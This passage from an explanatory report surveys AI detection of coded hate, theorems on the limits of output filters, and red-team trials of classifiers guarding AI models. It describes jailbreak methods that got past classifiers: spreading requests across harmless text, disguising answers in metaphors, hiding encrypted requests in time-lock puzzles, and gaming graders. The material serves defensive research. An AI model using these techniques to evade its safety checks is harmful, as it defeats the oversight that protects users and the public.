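The slurs also scored lower on average than the ordinary group names, especially the antisemitic slurs. Perspective apparently did not link some slurs to any group, so part of the drop for dogwhistles may come from unfamiliar vocabulary in general. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and most readers do not recognise a dogwhistle, so a low score can be a fair estimate of their reactions but useless for protecting the people under attack.

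### Coded hate and hostile metaphor since 2025

Newer models do considerably better when they receive detailed instructions. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) gave open models a codebook of 26 kinds of antisemitic statement, with definitions and examples, and tested them on 803 German posts that a specialist had labelled. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 83% at separating antisemitic posts from the rest. It agreed with the specialist on 88% of the posts, while a second human coder, who was not a specialist, did so on about 86% of a random half of them.

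The researchers collected the posts by searching for words such as the German for "Jew", "Israel" and "Zionist", so the sample would not have included posts that attacked Jews only through code words (dogwhistles). They acknowledge that their method may miss some forms of antisemitic speech.

Wiedemann and Wehrend also tested whether telling a model who wrote a post helps. A Jewish newspaper that reports an antisemitic incident may repeat the offensive words, but it is very unlikely to endorse them. The researchers say that adding the author's name drastically reduced false positives. The effect appears smaller in the precision figures, which rose from 68% to 72% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 87% to 86% for the best model.

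Hostile metaphor is harder to score because people disagree about which text contains it. Mendelsohn and Budak had roughly eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets on immigration for metaphors such as floods, vermin or an invading army. The judges' agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then scored tweets by combining GPT-4-Turbo's count of metaphorical words with a measure of how closely the whole tweet resembled typical examples of such metaphors.

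Given one tweet that at least 30% of the judges considered metaphorical and one that fewer did, the combined score ranked the first higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold of 80%, the figure rose to 86%. The method was therefore most reliable on the tweets that people found most obviously metaphorical. But people who support immigration also write of "waves" of immigrants, so a filter that flagged the metaphor would flag their tweets too.

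Some hostile writing contains neither a slur nor a metaphor. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) argue in *SoftHateBench* that filters usually detect thinly veiled hostile metaphors but often pass neutral-sounding arguments, about public safety for instance, that lead readers to a discriminatory conclusion. To catch these arguments, a classifier has to judge what they imply, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

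The closest test of allusion is Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues' *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), which covers eight open models and six kinds of figurative meaning in memes. A reader has to know Julius Caesar's boast to understand the allusion in a meme that says "I came, I saw, I complained". All eight models tended to find figurative meaning where human annotators had found none. Models also sometimes gave correct labels with bad explanations, including descriptions of things that were not in the picture. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the allusion.

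The trade-off between missing coded language and flagging it where there is none varies by model. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports a test on coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, with some loss of precision, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of the two.

### Whether understanding a reference makes it detectable

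A loaded reference can steer a model only if the model has information that connects the reference with its offensive meaning. The same model, or a similar one, could probably use that information to recognise the reference. If so, an insult like the one about the emperor is much less of a problem for semantic classifiers than for word filters, and detection should get better as models improve.

GPT-3's results on the glossary support this argument, because a definition and a single word were enough to draw out information the model already had. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives another example, in which a classifier needed background knowledge for a tweet that said "trump" had sought visas for foreign workers. An encyclopedia lookup returned a description of trump cards, but a language model supplied the information a classifier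 would need, the politician's history of hiring foreign workers at his properties.

Fillies and colleagues tested the link more directly. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered them in seven ways at five levels, producing 700 items. They then tested whether seven models could detect misinformation in each statement and, separately, recover the original words. As the alterations increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and recovery fell in 33. The two abilities therefore tend to decline together, as the argument implies.

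But GPT-4o's success at recovering the original words did not always match its success at flagging the statements. With code words, it could no longer recover most of the originals after about one substitution, but it kept flagging most of the statements until about two, presumably because the rest of the sentence was enough. With one kind of respelling, it stopped flagging most of the statements well before the highest level, even though it could recover most of the originals at every level.

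The difference may lie in the tasks. In the recovery task, the model had to work out what particular words stood for, while in the detection task it had to notice the problem on its own. GPT-3 needed a similar hint with the dogwhistles, and in the paired dialogues of MTMCS-Bench, models that could identify a harmful purpose when asked still sometimes helped the user. A developer could have the classifier spell out what a message implies before judging it. The study contained no true statements, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on detection. It also tested only misinformation, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to hate speech.

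Some researchers doubt that models understand figurative language well. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' results on metaphor tasks depend more on sentence length and shared vocabulary than on whether the text is metaphorical. This weakens the claim that models understand metaphors, but it may weaken the argument that they can detect insults less. Superficial associations that lead a model to continue an insult could also lead it to flag the insult, though it would be less reliable on unfamiliar wording.

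Meanings also change. A 1988 television advertisement supporting George Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who mentioned Horton that year were very conservative. Soon after critics called the advertisement racist, the members who mentioned him were much more liberal on average, and the name no longer worked as a dogwhistle. A classifier that had learnt the 1988 meaning would then have flagged the critics.

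Code words are a bigger problem on social media than in jailbreaks. A new code word works on social media as soon as enough people know it, but to steer a model, it must also be in the model's training data or in the conversation. If the user explains it in the conversation, the explanation is also available to an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the input that led to it. The danger is greater when the filter is older than the model and has no information about a term the model learnt in training.

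The most serious objection is that innocent and hostile uses share the same words. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary, such as "bankers", have harmless literal meanings, which may be more common than the covert ones. If one use in fifty of such a word is coded, a classifier that flags every use will be wrong 49 times out of 50. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) therefore treats the task as deciding which sense a word has in a particular text, such as whether "soy" refers to an ingredient or calls someone weak and effeminate. It also provides a large collection of coded examples for training models to do this.

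Telling a classifier to look for hidden meanings may not solve this. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 only about real dogwhistles, so they could not measure whether the word "secretly" also led it to assign hidden meanings to innocent phrases. When they asked it to list dogwhistles, about a third of the frequent suggestions they checked were wrong or missing from the glossary. The meme models also tended to find figurative meaning everywhere, which points to the same risk.

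*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, which can express pride or contempt. No system reliably agreed with the judgement of the communities concerned, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Explicit definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Defining both meanings of a word is evidently not enough to tell which one a speaker intends, and a classifier may have little information about the speaker.

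Finally, the filter may be a weaker model than the one it guards. Because it has to check every message, developers have a reason to choose a small, fast model. In the German test, with authors' names included, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51% and Llama 3.3 70B had 79%. Size is not the only factor, since Gemma 4 26B scored 59% and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scored 83%. But if a company used the smaller Llama to guard the larger one, the filter would miss nearly half of the antisemitic posts in this test, while the larger model would detect 87% of them. There is also a formal result about what a filter weaker than its model can miss.

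## Theoretical limits of filtering

That result is one of several theorems about what filters and safety training can achieve in principle. Unlike a test, a theorem applies to every filter that meets its assumptions, including filters nobody has built yet. However, those assumptions can differ greatly from the conditions real products face, and none of the theorems below is specifically about offensive language.

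### Enforcing a list and enforcing a meaning

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that a perfect filter on a model's answers exists exactly when the policy it enforces is decidable. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a perfect filter as one that blocks every output in the set and passes all others. They assume for the proof that the model can produce any finite string of characters, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices.

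A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm can take any string, always finish, and correctly answer whether the string belongs to the set. The even numbers are decidable, since an algorithm only has to check the last digit. The best-known undecidable set consists of the computer programs that eventually stop. Running a program will confirm that it stops if it does, but a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly answer whether a program stops for every program.

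If an algorithm can decide the policy, that algorithm can serve as the filter. For the converse, suppose someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a string is forbidden. They can run the model on every possible prompt, with every possible series of random choices, until it produces that string. The search may take extremely long, but it must end because the model can produce any string. They then give the filter the string and the prompt that produced it, and the filter's answer shows whether the string is forbidden. A perfect filter would therefore make the policy decidable, so an undecidable policy cannot have one.

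For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many errors. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and have a perfect filter, which undecidability rules out. A filter that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A list of banned phrases is decidable, because a word filter can check any text against it and always finish. Amer and colleagues point out that some patterns that take account of neighbouring words are also decidable, so a filter could flag "jerk" except when the next word is "chicken".

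A word filter can therefore enforce its list perfectly, but the people who wrote the list usually wanted to enforce something else, such as a rule against insulting colleagues. Suppose the blocklist in the earlier office example contains only the word "stupid".

| | Contains "stupid" | Does not contain "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| Insults a colleague | "Our manager is stupid" | The scene in which the intern asks where the strategy is |
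| Insults nobody | "I made a stupid mistake" | "The meeting is on Tuesday" |

The filter handles all four messages correctly according to the list, but it gets two of them wrong according to the rule, even though its code has no bug.

Amer and colleagues proved that three kinds of policy are undecidable. The first forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic. The second judges programs by what they do when they run. The third judges messages by what they would lead a reader to do, if the reader followed any instructions exactly and had unlimited time and memory. No person is like that, and the researchers stress that this "is not a theorem about persuasion". Their proofs also do not cover insults.

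Whether insults are decidable depends on the definition of an insult. A company could define an insult as any text that its classifier flags. This definition is decidable, since the classifier always gives an answer, and the classifier would enforce it perfectly. But it has the same weakness as the blocklist, because an employee who reported an insult that the classifier missed would be wrong by definition.

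The theorem also treats a policy as a fixed set of outputs, regardless of the conversation they appear in. Such a policy would have to either always forbid the office scene or always allow it, even though the scene is insulting only when it follows the story of the emperor. To catch this kind of insult, a policy would have to apply to whole conversations.

### Programs, codes and combined answers

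Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier applied Rice's theorem to filters in *LLM Censorship* (2023). According to this 1953 theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose, for example, that a filter could tell whether any given program deletes a file. For any harmless program, we can write a new one that first runs it and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if the original stops, so the filter would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can perfectly enforce a rule about what those programs do.

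Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and outputs. They therefore offer another argument, based on reversible codes, that covers outputs of limited length. They reason that if a text is forbidden, any encoded version the reader can decode should be forbidden too. They assume that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter receives only the output, not the code. Any output could then be an encoded version of a forbidden text, so the filter would have to forbid everything or nothing.

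Amer and colleagues show that a perfect filter always exists if outputs have a maximum length, because a program could in principle contain the complete list of forbidden outputs. This is compatible with the result of Glukhov and colleagues because the two papers define a policy differently. Amer and colleagues define it as a fixed set of strings, while for Glukhov and colleagues it depends on what the reader can decode. The second definition is closer to how dogwhistles and the office scene work.

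The argument about codes is much weaker against an exchange classifier, which also receives the user's explanation of the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not cover checks that combine inputs and outputs.

They also point out that a user can combine permitted outputs into something forbidden. An employee could ask for a comic sketch of a vain, unnamed boss, which many companies would allow, and later add the manager's name by hand. A user can also collect the pieces in separate conversations. A filter that checks one answer at a time has no information about the other pieces or how the user will combine them.

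Even a model limited to two answers could transmit any text, one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 500-character insult would take 4,000 conversations, so this is mainly of theoretical interest.

The practical risk depends on how much the user has to supply. No company could forbid a model from outputting letters, so a user could assemble an insult one letter at a time, but that user must already know the insult, and the model contributes nothing. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the risk needs assessing case by case. They recommend treating filtering as a security problem by limiting what untrusted users and inputs can access and by monitoring users.

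### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can work. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The answer is

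r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers does not help. For a small example, take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that two squarings give the same answer.

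In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The encryption key is the answer to a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out, but a filter that runs much faster doesn't have time to solve it. Without the answer, the filter cannot distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones, so if it passes nearly all the innocent prompts, it will also pass nearly all the disguised ones.

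Ball and colleagues extended the result. Two versions cover much more powerful filters, with any running time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the model has to help the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. Another version covers output filters, even those that run longer than the model. It depends on a definition of harm under which a hidden message can make an answer harmful even though no efficient filter can distinguish that answer from a safe one.

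These theorems show only that such models exist. The model in the main proof searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but they argue that flaws which once seemed artificial have led to real losses. For example, a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for programs that handle digital money, exploited such a flaw and cost more than $60 million.

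That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone when a model comes from an untrusted supplier. It is much weaker evidence about jokes that mock a manager, since the story of the emperor contains no encrypted message. A small classifier may still miss the insult, as the smaller Llama did with many posts in the German test. But no theorem makes that failure inevitable, and a better classifier of the same size might catch the insult.

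The main theorem does not cover filters as powerful as the model or checks that use the model's internal activations. Ball and colleagues doubt that an equally powerful filter would help much. A company would first have to ensure that the filter itself was safe, and could then use it in place of the model.

### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

All of these proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Cryptographers strongly suspect that they are, but there are basically no proofs of this (benwr, 2026, *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*). The question became more pressing in late 2026 because AI systems were making discoveries in cryptography.

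The standard time-lock puzzle fails if somebody can quickly find the two primes whose product is n. A large quantum computer could do this. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the same problem being hard. Despite the headline of *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, Tangermann (2026) notes that no AI company has publicly announced a break of RSA.

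Researchers have also based time-lock puzzles on a version of learning with errors, a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems are meant to resist quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the improvement applies to extremely large lattices and does not break any system in use.

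CIRG, a group that reviews incidents in cryptography, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and that some of the company's other findings strengthen the case for them. The basic form of learning with errors uses unstructured lattices, so the new algorithm does not threaten puzzles built on that form.

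CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation. Ball and colleagues do not name the hypothesis among their assumptions, so its refutation does not affect their theorems.

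Other discoveries may still be secret. Three US agencies said in a joint statement on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate upgrade of encryption the same day (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an Axios report that leading AI companies had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on breaking encryption, and adds that the companies have paused the work.

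The assumptions still stand on the public evidence, although they look less secure than they did in 2025. They would not necessarily all fail together. Breaking RSA would defeat the standard puzzle but not the lattice versions. The version of the theorem with a shared secret key needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and there are many candidates. If every assumption failed, the proofs would fail too, but that would not provide a better filter for insults.

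### Long prompts and rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself, without a filter. They treat the model's probabilities as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The researchers also assume that the two parts are distinguishable, meaning that each sentence generated by the bad part raises the log-odds in its favour by more than β on average. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

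Under these assumptions, they proved that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small margin ε. A sufficient length for the prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof uses the same kind of updating that Bigelow and colleagues later measured in their experiments on priming. After enough sentences typical of the bad part, the model behaves almost as if P₋ were the whole model. Because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, making the behaviour much rarer adds little protection. Reducing α from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the logarithmic term.

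Wolf and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama models that log 1/α might lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a length of about one to seven sentences. They then tested Llama 2 13B on text from a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. The original model's behaviour turned bad after roughly three sentences, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence.

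A user needs more text to elicit bad behavior in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's early answers will probably be well behaved and count as evidence for P₊ in everything that follows. An early refusal therefore makes later refusals more likely, though the theorem still guarantees that enough text from the user can overcome them.

The guarantee depends on the mixture describing a real model well. Nobody can extract the two parts from a model, so the experiment used the specially trained copy as a substitute for P₋. The theorem also does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely (α = 0). A limit on prompt length could also keep users from reaching the length they need.

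A more important restriction for jailbreaks through innocuous context is that the proof builds its prompts from sentences that the badly behaved part would write. If the behaviour is abuse, those sentences will probably be abusive, and a semantic classifier or even a word filter might well catch them. The theorem therefore does not show that harmless text can make a model abusive, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

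### What the theorems leave possible

Amer and colleagues themselves give the main reply to these results. Their theorem counts the outputs that a filter gets wrong but sets no minimum on how often those outputs occur. Suppose a filter is wrong about exactly one string of each length n, and the model produces that string with probability 0.001 × 2⁻ⁿ. The filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, but their probabilities add up to only 0.001, so it errs on about one in a thousand outputs.

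They also show that a low average error is always possible in principle. For any pattern of use, some finite set of outputs accounts for nearly everything the model produces, say 99.9%. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs in this set would never let a forbidden output through, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. But someone would first have to label the whole set correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every finite set.

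An average under ordinary use is little comfort when somebody is trying to defeat the filter. If a share a of uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability s and cause a loss of at least L each time, the expected loss per use is at least

a × s × L.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack and 20% of attacks succeed, a million uses produce about 20 forbidden outputs, even if the filter makes no errors on the other uses.

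A monitor can also perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it checks every action of a running program and can stop each one before it happens. No filter can always determine from a program's text alone whether the program will ever delete a file, but a monitor can stop the deletion. A company could use this approach to prevent its assistant from posting to the all-staff channel without approval.

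It is less helpful when the harm lies in the text itself, as it usually does with offensive language. The monitor then has to judge the text before the user receives it, which Amer and colleagues prove is no easier than filtering. Although the company can control where an insult goes, it still needs a way to recognise one.

### Error rates as policy

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect should not require a system never to produce a certain kind of output. It should instead state which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what use and against what adversary, and who reviews the mistakes. Their theorem does not strictly imply this for offensive language, because nobody has proved that offence is undecidable. The better reasons are that every filter tested so far makes errors and that people often disagree about the right answer.

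The company with the office assistant might replace the rule "the assistant must never insult a colleague" with two limits. In ordinary staff conversations, its filter may block at most one harmless answer in 1,000. Testers trying to obtain insults, with up to 50 attempts per request, may succeed on at most 5% of requests, as judged by a majority of three reviewers.

The company can also check whether it meets a limit like this, whereas no number of tests could confirm that the assistant will never insult anyone. If reviewers examined about 3,000 randomly chosen harmless answers and found that the filter had blocked none, the company could be 95% confident that the filter blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless answers.

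The policy should limit both misses and over-blocking, because a filter can reduce its misses to zero by blocking everything. Amer and colleagues add that over-blocking may also be unsafe, since a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy, but they do not claim to have found such a case.

The rates do not follow from the theorems, and choosing them is a value judgment. Whether any filter can meet the chosen rates has to be measured. Measuring this for attackers requires trials in which people deliberately try to get past a working classifier.

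## Red-team trials of classifiers that judge meaning

In red-teaming, companies invite people to attack a system and often pay them for each weakness they find. Anthropic has published detailed results from red-teaming the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer can look harmless to a classifier that receives it without the request. The trials dealt with this problem, which also arises with jokes about a manager.

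### From a written policy to a threshold

To build a semantic classifier, a developer starts with a written policy on what to forbid and what to allow. The developer then collects examples of both, labels them, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The model scores each new text, and the product blocks any text that scores above a threshold set by the developer.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the training data for Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team used more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and others by language models. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated those answers with a model that had no such training. It also paired dangerous requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that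 the classifier would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. Röttger and colleagues suspected this kind of lexical overfitting in chat models.

Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the unlabelled examples. Their votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels on a separate set. Automatic labelling makes a collection of this size affordable, but the classifier learns the labelling models' mistakes about what is harmful.

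Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to classify text for other models. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains how a guard model produces a score. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token:

s(x) = P(first token is "unsafe" | x).

The product flags x if s(x) is at least the threshold θ. Because x can include the user's messages as well as the answer, a guard model, unlike a word filter, can score the same sentence differently in different conversations. Suppose the scene in the quarterly meeting scores 0.3. A company with θ at 0.5 would let it through. Lowering θ to 0.2 would block the scene, but also every harmless office story that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

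### Guard models with fixed categories

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a newer model with 14 fixed categories, ranging from violent crimes to false information about elections. Its hate category covers answers that demean or dehumanise people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Vanity is not one of those characteristics, so mocking a vain manager is not hate under this policy. The defamation category requires a verifiably false statement that is likely to injure someone's reputation, so it hardly applies to a comic scene. Llama Guard 4 could therefore interpret the joke correctly and still be right to label it safe.

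In Meta's own English test, the model caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught an average of 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. Meta gives equal weight to 13 of the categories, so the averages do not show how well the model recognises hate. Wrongly flagging 11% of safe answers would be unworkable in most chat products, though ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than Meta's test items.

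Qwen3Guard has a broader policy. It includes insults and offensive language under "unethical acts", along with hate speech, threats and defamation. It also has a "controversial" label for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the product. To find such text, the team split its training data into halves, trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half, and used them to label the other half. The team marked an example as controversial if the two classifiers disagreed. People may not disagree about the same examples.

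Customers can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores for the largest version (8 billion parameters) in classifying English requests.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Both columns show the same classifier and differ only in how disputed cases are treated. The makers of ToxicChat and Aegis evidently labelled such cases differently. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0, using the better mode for each test set. This is reasonable for a customer who knows which mode suits its policy, but it favours Qwen3Guard over competitors with only one setting, the best of which averaged 87.0.

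### A policy supplied at run time

An ordinary classifier never receives the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. It infers the policy from labelled examples, so the developer must retrain it whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive a written policy with the text to judge, and reason about the text before giving a decision. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a test of this approach in which the researchers put the policy in one message and the conversation in another. The company with the office assistant could add a sentence to its policy that forbids mocking colleagues by comparing them to fictional characters, and it would not need to collect any examples.

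It is less certain that the model would apply the sentence correctly. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model was right under all of them. The larger safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. This strict scoring makes the models look less accurate than they are. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time under each policy would score only 47%.

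OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy. It also warns that the model's written reasoning may include invented content or misstate the policy, so a reviewer cannot rely on it to explain the decision accurately.

Reasoning also slows classification. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guard models took an average of 0.019 seconds without reasoning. Unrestricted reasoning increased that time by 170.7%, while one-sentence reasoning increased it by 34.9%. *RealGuard* (2026) describes another compromise, in which the model reasons through internal numerical states and a separate component writes out an explanation. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should examine, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of all computing in some OpenAI launches.

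### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts help with obtaining banned chemicals. A language model generated examples of each kind, and the researchers created more through translation, paraphrase and simulated jailbreaks.

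The researchers trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer.

The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, although the researchers calibrated this figure with participants' own reports, which may be too high. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Anthropic set ten questions and offered up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded the answers against lists of points taken from an unguarded model's answers.

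None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, even the most successful participant got only six questions answered across all their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use. In many of the higher-scoring reports, participants had also exploited the grading, for example by getting very long answers that happened to include many of the listed points. The grades may therefore overstate how much useful information participants got.

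A revised version was much less strict. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It let through fewer than 5% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the same model without classifiers. However, people had not red-teamed this version, and it covered only chemical weapons. The 2025 study thus tested one system against determined people and showed that a different one was practical.

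Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak, while Sharma and colleagues had reported none. Anthropic may have been referring to a later programme.

### Why separate checks failed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the two-classifier design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two weaknesses. Some attackers spread a request across pieces of harmless-looking text, so the input classifier had no obvious request to flag. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes with innocent names or metaphors whose meaning depended on the input. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not interpret these terms.

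The office scene has the same structure, since most of the insult comes from its connection with the earlier messages. Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block attempts to establish a code. But the classifier then has to predict, before the model has written anything, what a strange request will lead to.

Disguising an answer can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four answer options each. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Since guessing would give 25%, the first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

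This loss gives some protection against someone who needs correct instructions for a long technical process, but much less against offensive language. A model can mock a manager without technical expertise, and in the office example the disguise makes the joke funny. The two jailbreaks in the test used disguises that a reader could decode without seeing the input, so the experiment did not measure the loss from metaphors that depend on the earlier conversation.

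### Judging the exchange

The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the input alone, then checks each new batch of tokens as the model writes, with access to the whole preceding conversation.

The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or about 19 and 9 per million. Four of the attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

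The direction of the result is plausible, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally easy to break, and each query were equally likely to reveal a vulnerability, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. Queries are not really independent, since an attacker may send thousands of variations on one idea. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues do not think this affected the comparison much.

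Later trials strengthen the case, bringing the total for the exchange classifier and the two systems developed from it to 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. On the same assumptions, a difference this large from the old design would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The later systems had other improvements too, so this still does not isolate the effect of judging input and output together.

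### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set up a cascade, in which a smaller classifier, about one third of the size, checked every exchange first. The larger classifier examined only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged, about 10% of the total.

If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, checking every exchange with the small one uses about 0.33, and sending a tenth of them to the large one adds 0.1. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the 0.43-unit total. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, and the complete system used 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

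A first-stage false positive does not affect the user if the second classifier clears it. A first-stage miss is final, because the larger classifier never receives the exchange. The share of harmful exchanges that a cascade catches is

r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the share that the first stage passes on and r₂ is the share of those that the second stage flags. If r₁ is 99% and r₂ is 95%, the cascade catches about 94%. With r₁ at 60%, it would catch only 57%, however good the second classifier was at the cases it received.

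The first stage has to suit the kind of harm. OpenAI can begin with a classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, since a conversation about biological weapons nearly always will. Insults have no such common subject. An insulting story can be about a meeting, a football match or the weather, so a first stage for offensive language would have to recognise possible mockery in any setting, which is most of the task.

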